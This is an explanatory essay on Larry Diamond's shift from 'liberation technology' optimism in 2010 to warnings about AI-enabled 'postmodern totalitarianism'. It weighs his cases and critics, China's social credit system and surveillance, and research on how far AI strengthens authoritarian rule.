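# Larry Diamond on digital technology and democracy: from "Liberation Technology" to AI-enabled "postmodern totalitarianism"

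## Who Larry Diamond is and what he argued in 2010

Larry Diamond (born 1951) is an American political sociologist at Stanford University who studies how democracies arise, last and break down. He holds senior fellowships at the university's Hoover Institution and its Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, and he directed its Center on Democracy, Development and the Rule of Law (CDDRL) for six and a half years. His official biography, CDDRL's *Larry Diamond*, also records 32 years as founding co-editor of the *Journal of Democracy*, the periodical that carried both his 2010 essay on digital technology and the main objections to it. In 2009 he and two Stanford colleagues, Joshua Cohen and Terry Winograd, launched a Program on Liberation Technology to study how people use digital communication to defend rights, improve government and raise incomes. Google and the Bradley Foundation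 helped to fund it, according to a report on its first conference, CDDRL's *Can information technology transform authoritarian regimes?*

In 2010 Diamond argued that the internet and mobile phones could help citizens challenge authoritarian rule. By 2019 he was warning that artificial intelligence and mass data could give a state such as China near-total control of its people. The two arguments appear to conflict. How far he changed his mind depends on what he claimed in 2010, which was less than the title of his essay, "Liberation Technology", suggests.

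### The definition and three cases

In *Liberation Technology* (2010), Diamond used the term "liberation technology" for any information and communication technology that can expand political, social and economic freedom. In practice he meant the computer, the internet, the mobile phone and the services that run on them, such as Facebook and Twitter. He saw two advantages over radio and television. The new networks are decentralized and reach many people quickly, which suits grassroots organizing. And because users can send messages as well as receive them, they can also act as reporters or organizers.

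Because the definition includes the word "can", a phone network qualifies if citizens could use it to organize, even if the police also use it to find them. One can therefore call the internet a liberation technology in this sense without predicting who will gain from it, and Diamond described technology as "merely a tool". The essay thus depends mainly on its cases, which show digital tools widening public debate, exposing abuses and mobilizing protest.

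His main example of wider debate was Malaysia. The ruling coalition, Barisan Nasional, dominated print and broadcasting through ownership and monopoly, and repressive laws limited what journalists could publish. In November 1999 two journalists, Steven Gan and Premesh Chandran, put about $9,000 of their own money into an online newspaper, Malaysiakini. It almost immediately became known for revealing that an establishment paper had digitally cropped the jailed opposition leader, Anwar Ibrahim, out of a group photograph. It went on to report on corruption, police brutality and ethnic discrimination. In March 2008 Barisan Nasional lost its two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time since independence. By July of that year Malaysiakini was the country's most visited news site, with about 2.5 million visitors a month.

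Diamond credited online journalism with reducing the coalition's advantage in the media, but not with the result. He wrote that any transition to democracy would come mainly from an effective opposition and the blunders of an arrogant regime, though he conceded that one could hardly separate these causes from Malaysiakini's influence. Internet access rose from 15 percent of the population in 2000 to 66 percent in 2009, and the government chose to leave the network relatively free while it kept control of the newspapers. Gan and Chandran would have had much less room to work if it had censored both.

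Diamond used Kenya, where violence followed the disputed election of December 2007, to show how technology could expose abuses. Citizen journalists built Ushahidi (Swahili for "testimony") to record the violence. Anyone could report an incident by text message, e-mail or web form, and the software combined the reports on a map in real time. About 45,000 Kenyans used it. Other groups then used the software to track xenophobic attacks in South Africa and to monitor elections in India, Mexico, Lebanon and Afghanistan. These figures measure uptake, but Diamond offered no evidence on whether the map prevented an attack or helped to convict anyone.

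Patrick Meier, who worked on Ushahidi and wrote his dissertation under Diamond's supervision, was also cautious about Diamond's claim that citizens had already used such tools to bring down authoritarian governments. In *Is Ushahidi a Liberation Technology?*, he called it "a bold statement". He noted that research in the field consisted largely of qualitative case studies, and he wanted data on many campaigns.

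Diamond's example of mobilization was Iran. On 13 June 2009 the government announced that President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had won re-election with 62 percent of the vote. Accounts of fraud spread through blogs, chatrooms and social networks. Iran already had some 60,000 regularly updated blogs. On 17 June supporters of the opposition candidate, Mir Hosein Musavi, used Twitter to draw tens of thousands of people to a rally in Tehran, and some later demonstrations of this "Green Movement" apparently drew two to three million. A 37-second video of a young woman, Neda Agha-Soltan, dying during the 20 June protests spread worldwide.

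The Iranian regime survived. Diamond reported that it slowed the internet to a crawl while officials searched traffic for protest material, and that it tortured dissidents for their e-mail passwords to find others. He wrote that digital technology "could not stop bullets and clubs". Yet his firmest prediction was about Iran. He argued that the internet had linked the opposition inside the country with the diaspora and had created the awareness and capacity to mobilize that "will eventually bring down autocracy in Iran". He thought the timing would depend in large part on how freely and securely Iranians could communicate online.

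### China and the limits of the argument

The essay opens with the death of Sun Zhigang, a 27-year-old in China. In March 2003, police in Guangzhou stopped him, and he could not produce a temporary living permit or identification. They sent him to a detention center, where he died in the infirmary three days later. Officials recorded the cause as a heart attack, but an autopsy his parents authorized showed that he had been brutally beaten. A newspaper, *Southern Metropolis Daily*, confirmed the story and published it on 25 April. Websites and other papers across the country repeated it, and people began to post their own experiences of "Custody and Repatriation", the rules under which police detained rural migrants who lacked permits. An online petition gathered wide support. By the end of June, the government had found twelve people guilty and announced that it would close all of its more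 than 800 migrant detention centers.

Local officials then jailed the paper's editor, Cheng Yizhong, and three colleagues. The lawyer Xu Zhiyong defended them and published the legal documents on a website, which the authorities closed. Cheng was released without charge but lost his job. In July 2009 the authorities shut down Xu's organization and arrested him for tax evasion, a charge Diamond called politically motivated.

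In Diamond's account, optimists saw in these events the internet's power to embolden individuals and build a civil society. Pessimists replied that nothing fundamental had changed: the Communist Party remained unaccountable, had crushed the movement of rights lawyers, and had built an unmatched system of digital censorship. "Both perspectives have merit," Diamond wrote. The facts of the case support him, though they also show that the internet's role was limited. It spread the news of how Sun died, which a newspaper and an autopsy had established. Although the government gave up a detention rule, it kept its power to decide who may publish.

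Diamond described how a handful of state-run operators controlled all of China's connections to the outside world. Fifty thousand internet police removed "harmful content", usually within 24 to 48 hours, and the state paid a quarter of a million people to post favorable comments. But he also believed that Chinese users were inventive and produced too much communication for the state to monitor it all. Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic reform, supports either view. More than 300 intellectuals and activists released it online in December 2008, and over 5,000 other citizens, including factory workers and farmers, signed it within a month. The authorities closed many blogs that supported it, including the entire site through which many of the signatures had come.

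Diamond was wary of enthusiasm about technology. He pointed out that the printing press prepared the way for the Reformation and modern democracy, but also helped centralized states grow and prompted them to censor. Victorians hailed the telegraph as an instrument of peace, but the bloodiest century in history followed. Even in free countries, online media could become an "echo chamber" in which like-minded people egg each other on, and terrorists, criminals and spies also used open networks. He saw a technological race between democrats and dictatorships, in which dictatorships such as Iran's had recently gained ground. He proposed ways for democracies to respond and concluded that people, organizations and governments would decide who prevailed.

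Diamond was less cautious about past revolutions. He wrote that liberation technology had been instrumental in "virtually all" mass mobilizations for democracy or political reform since January 2001, when Filipinos summoned by text message helped to drive President Joseph Estrada from office. He also cited Ukraine's 2004 Orange Revolution. But as mobile phones spread, almost any large crowd would have used them, whether its uprising succeeded or failed, so their use does not show that they made the difference.

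### Objections from Deibert, Rohozinski and Morozov

The *Journal of Democracy* printed a reply of sorts in its next issue, by Ronald Deibert, a political scientist who directs the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto, and Rafal Rohozinski, a security consultant. The two had founded the OpenNet Initiative, which documents internet filtering around the world. *Liberation vs. Control* (2010) cites Diamond's essay in its first note as the source of the phrase "technologies of liberation". Deibert and Rohozinski argued that the question of whether the internet liberates or controls is itself misleading. They compared cyberspace to a "gangster-dominated version of New York", where public and private authorities, civic groups and criminals all compete, and thought it dubious to attribute any single social outcome to it.

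They also argued that although journalists and activists publicize the democratic uses of a new tool, its most inventive users are often criminals and extremists, who must keep moving to avoid capture. The attacks on Georgian government websites during the 2008 war with Russia came from networks of hijacked computers that criminals had earlier used for extortion. For a poor young programmer under an authoritarian government, an e-mail scam may be a way out of poverty and, in that sense, a liberation.

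The rest concerned what Deibert and Rohozinski called next-generation controls. The Great Firewall, China's system for filtering the internet, is conspicuous, and such filters are relatively easy to get around. Governments had therefore added methods that leave fewer traces. They used libel and security laws to frighten writers into silence, pressured companies to remove material, or disabled a site only during an election or a protest, when the failure could pass for a technical fault. In China, Skype's local partner had secretly monitored democracy activists' chats. If these controls matter most, a program to fund "firewall-busting" software spends its money on the weakest part of the system. Deibert and Rohozinski saw a role for such software, but only as a supplement to political strategy.

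In *Texting Toward Utopia*, Evgeny Morozov, a technology writer and author of *The Net Delusion* (2011), had called conclusions about a democratizing internet premature. In *Whither Internet Control?* (2011), he distinguished technological control, such as a filter that blocks certain keywords, from sociopolitical control, which works through law, intimidation and prison. Circumvention tools defeat only the filter. A government that can no longer block a blog can still arrest the blogger, so "if censorship becomes infeasible, imprisonment may become inevitable". Defeating technological control completely could therefore leave dissidents worse off, facing barriers that no software can remove.

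Morozov added that a tool built for dissidents can help a government identify them. Haystack, a program that American activists designed for Iranians after the 2009 protests, gave the Iranian government a strong reason to watch its users, since anyone who ran it was presumably an opponent. He also expected surveillance to improve. Advertisers were already profiling people by what they read and whom they knew, and he imagined censors doing the same, so that a banker could browse freely while a friend of activists could reach only government websites. Such a system, combining artificial intelligence with analysis of social networks, would avoid the economic damage of crude blocking, removing one of the main reasons governments had for limiting censorship. He also imagined hard-liners in Iran using face recognition to identify people in photographs of street protests.

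Diamond wrote before either text appeared, but his essay partly answers them. He drew on an earlier book by Deibert, Rohozinski and others for his account of filtering. He also described paid commentators, provider liability and torture to obtain passwords, and he urged democracies to defend arrested bloggers. He agreed that politics would settle the outcome, but he did not answer Morozov's claim that better circumvention may itself lead to harsher repression. Diamond called freedom of access the "overriding challenge", but access does little to help people whom the state lets speak and then jails.

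Diamond included essays by all three critics alongside his own in the 2012 book *Liberation Technology*, which he edited with Marc F. Plattner. By then protesters had overthrown the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt. According to the publisher's description of the book, from the Journal of Democracy, the technology was instrumental in freeing both countries, but the governments of China and Iran had used it just as effectively.

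### What became of the cases

Malaysia came closest to what Diamond expected. Barisan Nasional lost the May 2018 general election, its first defeat since independence, largely for the political reasons he had named. Opposition parties had united, and a corruption scandal over the state investment fund 1MDB had discredited the prime minister. Anwar Ibrahim, whom the newspaper had cropped from the photograph, became prime minister in November 2022, though in a government that included Barisan Nasional. Online journalism's contribution to this result is no easier to isolate than it was in 2008.

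Xu Zhiyong's story supports the pessimists' view. A Beijing court sentenced him to four years in prison in 2014 for "gathering a crowd to disturb public order". He resumed his activism after his release in 2017, and police detained him again in February 2020, two months after he met with about twenty others in Xiamen. A court in Shandong tried him behind closed doors and sentenced him in April 2023 to 14 years for subversion. China Change's *Full Text of Xu Zhiyong’s Court Judgment* (2026) first made the text public in English. The acts that the judges held against him included articles on his personal blog and on a movement website, groups on the messaging service Telegram, and training in nonviolent action over Zoom. Two witnesses told China Change's editors that police had coerced or invented the most damaging phrases in the testimony.

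These are liberation technologies in Diamond's sense, and the activists successfully used them to find one another, publish and train. The state then used their online activity to convict them, much as Morozov had feared. A single prosecution cannot show that better tools cause harsher sentences, and the court also relied heavily on the meetings that Xu and his friends held in person, but the tools did not protect him. In prison he has had to perform forced labor while cell-mates watch him round the clock, according to the legal scholar Teng Biao, quoted in Radio Free Asia's *Prominent Chinese dissident Xu Zhiyong cut off from other inmates*. ChinaAid's *Family challenges prison restrictions on Chinese human rights lawyer Ding Jiaxi* (2026) reports that Ding, who had organized the Xiamen meeting with Xu and whom the same court tried separately, was still serving a 12-year sentence in November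 2026, when his wife was applying to visit him.

The forecast about Iran is harder to judge. The Green Movement failed to change the regime, as The American Prospect's *Web Light, Web Darkness*, a review of Morozov's book, observed. Diamond set no date, so the Islamic Republic's survival in any given year cannot refute him, and its fall would support him only if online networks had helped cause it. His condition, that Iranians be able to communicate freely and securely, is easier to examine. Late in 2026 the research group GFW Report published tests of CircumVolve, an AI system that searches for ways past state filters. It found 47 methods, 27 of them new to the research literature; 34 worked against China's filters and 20 against Iran's, according to China Digital Times' *【CDT报告汇】GFW Report使用AI突破防火墙，反审查技术迎来新进展（外二篇）* (2026). The race Diamond described in 2010 was still going on, and AI was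 now helping people get past the filters. The figures do not measure whether those people are safe from arrest.

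## His 2018–2019 warning about AI and China

In 2010 Diamond believed that Chinese users communicated too much online for the state to monitor it all. By February 2018 he expected software to remove that limit. *China's Surveillance State Should Scare Everyone* (2018), which he wrote with Anna Mitchell for *The Atlantic*, presents China as racing to become the first country with pervasive "algorithmic surveillance", in which software rather than people sorts and interprets data about the population. This short article for general readers contains most of the reasoning behind Diamond's warning a year later about "postmodern totalitarianism".

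### The argument of 2018

China had long planned a "Golden Shield", a system that would let officials call up local, regional and national records on any citizen, but most of what it had built was the Great Firewall. Mitchell and Diamond argued that advances in AI, data mining and storage now allowed the Communist Party to build the rest.

The first step was to merge the files kept by government offices with the sweeping data that companies held on what people bought and said. These companies included Alibaba, the online retailer, and Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat. Unlike American companies, Chinese companies had to assist government surveillance, though Mitchell and Diamond could imagine Amazon or Facebook in the same position. Software would analyze the combined records and keep a current profile of each person's politics, comments, associations and shopping.

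Cameras would extend the system into physical space. In 2015 the national police had called for a video network that was "omnipresent, completely connected, always on and fully controllable", with facial recognition to match people in the street to photographs in a national identity database. Mitchell and Diamond cited an estimate by the research firm IHS Markit that China had 176 million cameras and planned to have 450 million by 2020.

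The state would then reduce all these records to a single "citizen score". A high score might bring faster internet service or a quicker visa to Europe, and a low one might bar a person from traveling by train or plane. Buying diapers could raise the score, while buying video games or posting true news that the government disliked could lower it. A friend's political post might count too, so dissidents would become pariahs because knowing them could hurt a person's score. Morozov had imagined much the same in 2011, with censors who restricted people according to whom they associated with.

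People who expect the state to read their data and record their movements will avoid voicing criticism without anyone having to arrest them. Mitchell and Diamond wrote that this self-censorship "is exactly the point of the program". They added that China's repressive technologies tended to spread to other authoritarian governments.

Some of this was already happening. The government constantly monitored the phones and social media of human-rights activists, and officials in the city of Fuzhou were publishing the names of jaywalkers and even sending them to employers. Mitchell and Diamond's account of the score was much more speculative. They acknowledged that nobody yet knew what data it would use, and they relied on commentators' guesses about diapers and games. Yet they stated without qualification that the score would exist and "will be mandatory by 2020". Their claim about self-censorship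 does not depend on that forecast, because someone who thinks the police can identify a face at a demonstration has a reason to stay at home even without a score.

### "Postmodern totalitarianism"

In January 2019 the *Journal of Democracy* published four articles on digital repression, beginning with a five-page overview by Diamond, *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*. Diamond (2019) observed that people had once hailed social media as a force for liberation but had rapidly come to see them as a major threat to freedom and democratic stability. He used the term "postmodern totalitarianism" for what authoritarian rulers could achieve with new digital technology, especially AI, and gave China's surveillance and social control projects as his example. Figueredo Rodríquez summarizes the idea in a review of the essay, *To free or not to free?*, as a state that searches each person's digital footprint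 for signs of "political and social reliability", until freedom becomes an illusion.

In his 2010 essay, Diamond wrote that totalitarian regimes could commandeer radio and television "for fanatical mobilization and total state control", and that authoritarian states could do something similar with digital technology. The system he and Mitchell described in 2018 is new in that it aims at control with little need for mobilization. It uses software to draw conclusions about people from how they shop, travel and talk to friends. The work of surveillance also changes. In *The Mandarin in the Machine*, a review of Josh Chin and Liza Lin's book *Surveillance State*, Dobson described China as having exchanged "shoe-leather surveillance tools" for Silicon Valley sophistication.

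In the 2019 essay, Diamond also blamed the "deeply problematic business model" of social media for political damage in democracies. Deibert (2019), who had criticized Diamond in 2010, explained in a companion article that the companies watch their users closely to target advertisements and design their products to be addictive. Democracy Digest's *‘Postmodern totalitarianism’?* reproduces Diamond's account of the damage. Users gather in echo chambers. Partisan newspapers and television stations also create echo chambers, but they exercise some editorial control, whereas anyone can publish anything online. Organized groups can exploit the absence of editors, as Russia's Internet Research Agency did in American and European elections.

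The essay's two halves, on advertising and on dictatorship, are connected because the detailed surveillance companies carry out for profit is also, as Deibert pointed out, "a valuable proxy for authoritarian control". A government that can compel a company to hand over its data does not need to collect the data itself. Diamond later reviewed Deibert's book *Reset* with admiration. In *Rebooting Democracy*, he called Deibert a scholar "not given to hyperbole" and reported his view that societies risk irreversible losses of freedom and privacy unless they place democratic controls on digital technology.

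The other two companion articles add detail to the argument about AI. In *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression*, Feldstein (2019) called AI a "higher-order capability" because it makes other surveillance tools work together. He described Chinese companies supplying facial recognition to a Malaysian security force and Zimbabwe's government. Xiao Qiang (2019), the founder of China Digital Times, documented how China was linking people's identities to their activities through real-name registration, cameras, voice recognition and DNA.

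*Ill Winds* (Diamond, 2019), a book on the global threats to democracy, placed these dangers within a broader argument that democracy depends on American leadership and that free countries can still make the internet safe for democracy. Technology was one of several dangers, and not the largest. In *Breaking Out of the Democratic Slump*, Diamond (2020) wrote that the most blatant authoritarian regimes were becoming more repressive, "often aided by new digital technologies of surveillance and control". But he attributed much of the decline of democracy to elected populists who captured courts, newspapers and election commissions, which can be done without AI.

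### What changed after 2010

The largest change is in the state's capacity to monitor its citizens. In 2010 Diamond described a contest between people, with more than 380 million internet users in China and 50,000 internet police, or about 7,600 users for each officer. The state first narrowed this gap by hiring more people. According to Xiao, state media revealed in 2013 that the government employed more than two million "microblog monitors" to report posts to the censors. By 2018 Diamond expected software to analyze the "staggering volumes of data" that people could not. The volume of communication had protected individuals in 2010 because an official was unlikely to read any one message, but software can use that volume to build a fuller profile of each person.

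This also weakens the forms of evasion that had impressed him. In 2010 he described young Chinese bloggers who mocked censorship with a cartoon "grass mud horse", whose Chinese name is an obscene pun. A pun can get past a filter that looks for forbidden words, but it is less useful against a system that records who posted it, who shared it and where they were.

Diamond's view of companies changed too. In 2010 he criticized Western firms such as Nokia-Siemens for selling surveillance and filtering equipment to dictatorships. Google, by contrast, had just withdrawn its search service from China after a dispute over censorship, and admirers left flowers outside its offices. By 2018 he saw the data that technology companies collect in their ordinary business as part of the problem, and Google was considering returning to China. Xiao described its secret "Project Dragonfly", reported that August,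 as a search app that would block forbidden results and link searches to users' phone numbers.

He had also become less confident in mass protest. The 2010 essay describes how a flood of text messages in Xiamen in 2007 led the authorities to suspend work on a chemical plant. Xiao argued that officials could now use big data to anticipate such surges and act before a protest formed. In his 2020 article, Diamond wrote that almost all the hopes raised by Iran's Green Movement and the Arab uprisings "fell short", and he noted the "discouraging record" of mass protest in deeply authoritarian countries. He did not blame surveillance for these failures, and he still found encouragement in Sudan, Algeria, Armenia and Hong Kong.

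Much of the warning was already present in 2010. Diamond had called China's control of cyberspace "quasi-Orwellian", reported its attempts to end anonymity online, complained that dictatorships "eagerly share their worst practices with one another", and worried about echo chambers. In 2018–2019 he still thought governments and citizens could turn technology to different ends, and he still asked democracies to respond. He also phrased both claims as possibilities, writing that liberation technology "can" expand freedom and that AI has "the potential" to fuel totalitarianism. To shift his emphasis from freedom to totalitarianism, Diamond had to abandon only one important premise about China, that its government could not keep up with its people.

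Diamond also continued to mix careful general claims with confident specific forecasts. In 2010 he predicted that online networks would help end autocracy in Iran, and in 2018 he made a similarly confident forecast about the citizen score.

### What became of the citizen score

No such score existed in 2020, and none exists now. *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, a study by the Berlin-based China institute MERICS, updated in 2022, found that an all-encompassing score had not been part of the original plan. The government wanted comprehensive digital files on whether people and companies obeyed the law. Xiao's article suggests how the misunderstanding arose. The State Council's 2014 plan anticipated an entry on each citizen by 2020, its target date, and Mitchell and Diamond, like many others, mistook this record for a grade.

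Several of their most alarming details came from a separate project called Sesame Credit, a voluntary app that gave users a three-digit score. Ant Financial, a subsidiary of Alibaba, created it in 2015. The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* traces the detail about diapers to one of the company's executives, who suggested that people who bought them might seem more trustworthy than people who bought beer. Friends' scores accounted for only 5 percent of a user's score. Mitchell and Diamond called the app a "private-sector precursor" to the government's system, but the central bank had refused it an official credit license in 2017, the year before their article appeared. It did so partly because Alibaba would have been assessing customers to whom it also sold goods and made loans.

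The social credit system that did develop is a loose collection of programs, most of which do not use scores. It grew out of efforts to deal with counterfeit goods, bad debts and disregard for regulations, and it relies mainly on blacklists, to which regulators can add a person or company by hand for a serious violation, such as fraud or illegal dumping of pollutants. The largest blacklist, run by the Supreme People's Court, contains about nine million people who have not complied with court orders. Some blacklisted people cannot buy plane or high-speed rail tickets. Xiao reported that such restrictions had affected more than 11 million would-be air travelers by mid-2018 and attributed them to poor scores, but The China Story attributes such restrictions to the blacklists.

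These penalties can be severe. The court has blacklisted companies over unpaid fines of just 500 yuan and barred their executives from flying or leaving the country. But a system that mainly punishes debtors and fraudulent businesses gives critics of the government little additional reason to keep quiet.

Some cities did try something closer to the 2018 forecast. *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*, a brief from the Stanford research center SCCEI, summarizes Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas's study of "Meritown", their name for a city of one million people. They analyzed its 2019 rules, spent time in three of its communities and conducted more than 100 interviews. Every adult received a score that was linked to a national identity number and started at 1,000 points. The city had 124 rules that rewarded behavior and 265 that punished it. The highest scorers got discounts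 on their heating bills, while those with the lowest grade faced police monitoring.

Meritown's rules were also political. Of the 71 "severe" offenses that immediately lowered a person's grade, a quarter were political, the largest share of any category. Two-thirds of the political offenses involved petitioning the local government, which Chinese law allows. So Mitchell and Diamond were right that Chinese officials might use a score to discourage legal forms of complaint, but wrong about the scale of such scoring and how it would collect information. Of China's roughly 330 cities, 19 had local systems of this type, and Meritown's monitored the widest range of behavior. It took some data from banks and traffic police. For everyday conduct, such as how people disposed of their trash, it relied on reports from neighborhood committee staff, a method closer to older, in-person surveillance than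 to algorithmic surveillance.

The central government then restricted these experiments. In 2019 its planning agency ordered cities to use points only to reward people, not to punish them. At the end of 2020, after Chinese lawyers objected and some cities began to penalize people for not wearing masks, Beijing limited blacklisting to serious violations of law. Rongcheng, the best-known site of mandatory scoring, made its program voluntary. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that residents no longer cared about collecting points.

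China's social credit system continues, mainly as business regulation. Interesse's *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses* describes March 2025 guidelines with 23 measures, under which seriously dishonest companies can lose access to government funds, tax incentives and securities offerings. The planning agency published a draft national law in 2022, but NPC Observer's page tracking the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed it as "not yet enacted" in January 2026. Officials have been trying for over two decades to agree on what the system is for, so it is a poor example of a state that knows exactly how to use its data.

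### Cameras, and what survives of the warning

The camera forecast probably contains a simpler mistake. Xiao began with the same figure as Mitchell and Diamond, 176 million cameras, but reported plans for 626 million by 2020, an increase of exactly 450 million. The *Atlantic* article probably gave this planned increase as the total. If so, Mitchell and Diamond understated the projection they were relying on. Both figures are for planned cameras, not for how many China installed or how many could recognize a face.

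The number of cameras also matters less than the data the police can connect them to. The 2019 evidence on these connections supports Diamond's concern better than the citizen score did. Under a program called Sharp Eyes, the government aimed to cover certain kinds of public space completely by 2020 and to let officials cross-check footage from across the country. The police worked with the company iFlytek on software to pick out particular voices in phone calls. In Xinjiang, the western region home to the largely Muslim Uyghurs, guidelines from 2017 required DNA samples from all residents aged 12 to 65. Officials attached these biometric records to each person's household registration. Xiao called the region a "frontline laboratory", and the merging of data that Mitchell and Diamond had feared was already well advanced there.

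Specialists who reject the claim that China gives every citizen a score still see dangers in its surveillance. In *China’s social credit score*, a MERICS analysis, Brussee called the score "more bogeyman than reality" and urged readers to worry about other, more invasive practices, "and not just in China". Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) reported that China still had no comprehensive score but that its citizens were no better protected from state control. The court that convicted Xu Zhiyong in 2023 relied on his articles, online groups and meetings, which police can find without scoring every citizen.

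The claim that companies would help the state watch its citizens also holds, though in a different form. The social credit system did not absorb all of Alibaba's and Tencent's records. Xiao noted that, as of mid-2017, its central platform relied chiefly on government sources, with more than thirty agencies supplying 400 datasets, and MERICS found that agencies still had difficulty sharing data years later. But the party does hire corporations to watch online opinion and spot trouble before it spreads, according to a July 2026 article summarized on the Journal of Democracy's *Digital technology* page. It does so because monitoring so many people is technologically demanding. Diamond had made the same point in 2010, when he thought the task was too large for the state, which now pays companies to help.

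## How far AI strengthens authoritarian rule

Dictators have always needed many people to find out what everyone thinks. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, eventually had about 90,000 employees and 190,000 informants for a population of 16 million. The economist Lionel Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, cites these figures to show how much such a system costs. At the same ratio, China would need about 25 million watchers. Page suggests that a totalitarian state could instead assign an AI agent to each citizen to read messages and look for early signs of disloyalty. Mitchell and Diamond reached much the same conclusion in 2018.

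Autocrats also need people to act on the results of surveillance. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that this need restrains them because people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be", while AI-controlled armed drones would not. He also thought that a sufficiently powerful AI could read all the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who had never said so. He considered China the most likely place for this to happen, but also worried about democracies and AI companies like his own. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he repeated that trained people are more likely than an automated army to object to an unlawful order.

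Other researchers believe that AI gives autocrats new problems along with new powers. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026), L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian accept that digital surveillance can silence people and identify opponents, but they doubt that any system can achieve predictive control of a whole population. In *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a 2026 article for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues conclude that AI has not given established autocracies total control. They think it is more useful to governments that are still becoming autocratic.

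Amodei and his opponents are partly addressing different questions, because he is describing AI systems that do not exist yet and they rely mostly on what has happened in China so far. Their evidence can show whether AI has been moving China in the direction he forecasts, though it cannot refute the forecast itself.

### Errors and who pays for them

Predictive software scores how likely each person is to cause trouble, and officials must choose the score at which the police act. If they lower that threshold, they catch more real opponents but also flag more harmless people (false positives), while raising it spares more harmless people but misses more real opponents (false negatives). Anastasopoulos and Lian call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma".

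Suppose that 100 of a city's 1,000,000 people are organizing against the government. On a loose setting, the software identifies 99 percent of the organizers and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. On a strict setting, it identifies 60 percent of the organizers and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of everyone else.

| Setting | Organizers caught | Organizers missed | Innocent people flagged | Organizers as a share of those flagged |
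|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | about 1% |
| Strict | 60 | 40 | about 100 | about 38% |

On the loose setting, the software classifies 99 percent of the city's people correctly, but 99 of every 100 people on the police's list are innocent because nearly everyone it checks is harmless. On the strict setting, the list is short enough to be useful, but 40 organizers stay free. Better software would reduce both kinds of error. Officials would still have to trade one against the other, but the tradeoff would harm them less and could become unimportant even if it never disappeared.

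Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that politics makes the errors worse. Beijing judges local officials on whether they prevent protests and petitions, which gives them reasons to target too many people and to manipulate their statistics. When the public reacts angrily, the central government loosens the controls, then tightens them again around the next sensitive moment. They call these cycles "threshold whiplash".

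But false positives restrain a government only if they cause it problems, such as protests by the families of the 9,999 innocent people, businesses losing workers or police wasting their time. In Xinjiang, where the monitoring of Uyghurs includes AI risk scores, Carrozza and colleagues concede that the technology works as intended. A government that treats a whole people as suspect has little reason to see flagging an innocent person as a mistake.

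The police could also check the list before acting on it by running a second program over the 10,098 people the loose setting flags. If that program had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would leave about 98 organizers and 100 innocent people, which is far better than the strict setting. Such checks are getting cheaper. Feldstein and Joshi (2026) report in *The Disruptive Politics of AI* that the cost of running advanced models is falling so fast that even weaker states can afford to use them for repression. But two programs that read the same phone records will probably make some of the same mistakes, such as flagging a man who happens to live next door to an organizer.

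Second checks are also less useful when people change how they behave. Chinese citizens wear masks, write in code and move from public posts to private chats. Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, argues that repression therefore damages the data that AI needs. If people are afraid to write anything sensitive, a censorship program has few examples to learn from. In an experiment with Chinese censorship data, he found that the AI's accuracy fell as earlier censorship and repression increased. It fell furthest in a crisis, when people suddenly said what they thought, and more data did not easily solve the problem, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Newer language models may be less affected, since they learn from text written around the world and could recognize criticism that Chinese users never dared to post.

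Surveillance can frighten people even when it is inaccurate. In *The "Calibration Dilemma"*, the University of Georgia's summary of the research, Anastasopoulos says that much of AI's value to a dictator comes from people's belief that it sees everything, which he calls a bluff. He hopes that people will be less afraid once they understand how often the software fails, but that may be too hopeful. Someone who learns that the police often arrest the wrong person has a new reason to be afraid, and less reason to think obedience will keep them safe.

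### Whether surveillance reduces protest in China

The most careful evidence that AI helps the police comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with nearly three million government purchasing contracts, including 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. When unrest rose in a prefecture, an administrative area usually centered on a city, its police bought more facial-recognition AI the next quarter.

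Police buy AI where unrest is already common, so simply comparing places with and without it would not reveal its effect. Beraja and colleagues instead used weather, such as rain and thunder, which affects whether people protest on a given day but is outside police control. They tested whether conditions that favored unrest produced less of it where police had already accumulated more AI.

An increase in police AI of one standard deviation, a measure of how much prefectures typically differ, cut the effect of the weather by a quarter. The same increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half, while cameras alone had no effect. AI that hospitals, schools and other agencies had bought also had no effect, so the result probably does not just reflect better-run local governments.

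On the labor limit, the study found that a year after police departments bought AI, they were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks rather than on patrol. AI seems to have replaced some of the labor of repression and changed the kind of work that remained. The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after a company won its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about 49 percent more software and was three times as likely to begin exporting. Mitchell and Diamond had warned that China's repressive technology would spread, and police spending in response to domestic protest appears to have helped fund its development.

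The finding about protest is open to some doubt. The reduction of a quarter is only marginally statistically significant in the simplest analysis, though more clearly so when the economists account for population. Their counts of unrest also come from news reports, so the study would exaggerate how many protests were prevented if police with more AI were better at keeping protests out of the news. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors generally do not target reports of local unrest, and that counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, are very similar. They do not think China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

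Carrozza and colleagues cite the China Dissent Monitor, a project that records protests, which shows that public dissent has continued to rise as digital control has increased. People still protest over unpaid wages, seized land and pollution because censorship does not solve these problems. But as Carrozza and colleagues acknowledge, protest can rise overall and still be lower than it would have been without facial recognition.

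Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, disagrees with this emphasis on technology. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), he argues that surveillance in China depends mainly on the Communist Party's organization, which reaches into neighborhoods, workplaces and universities, and on police who recruit informants and watch people they have listed as risks. Cameras and software make the system more effective, but the party built its network of people first. Meritown's scoring program fits his account because it relies on neighborhood committee staff.

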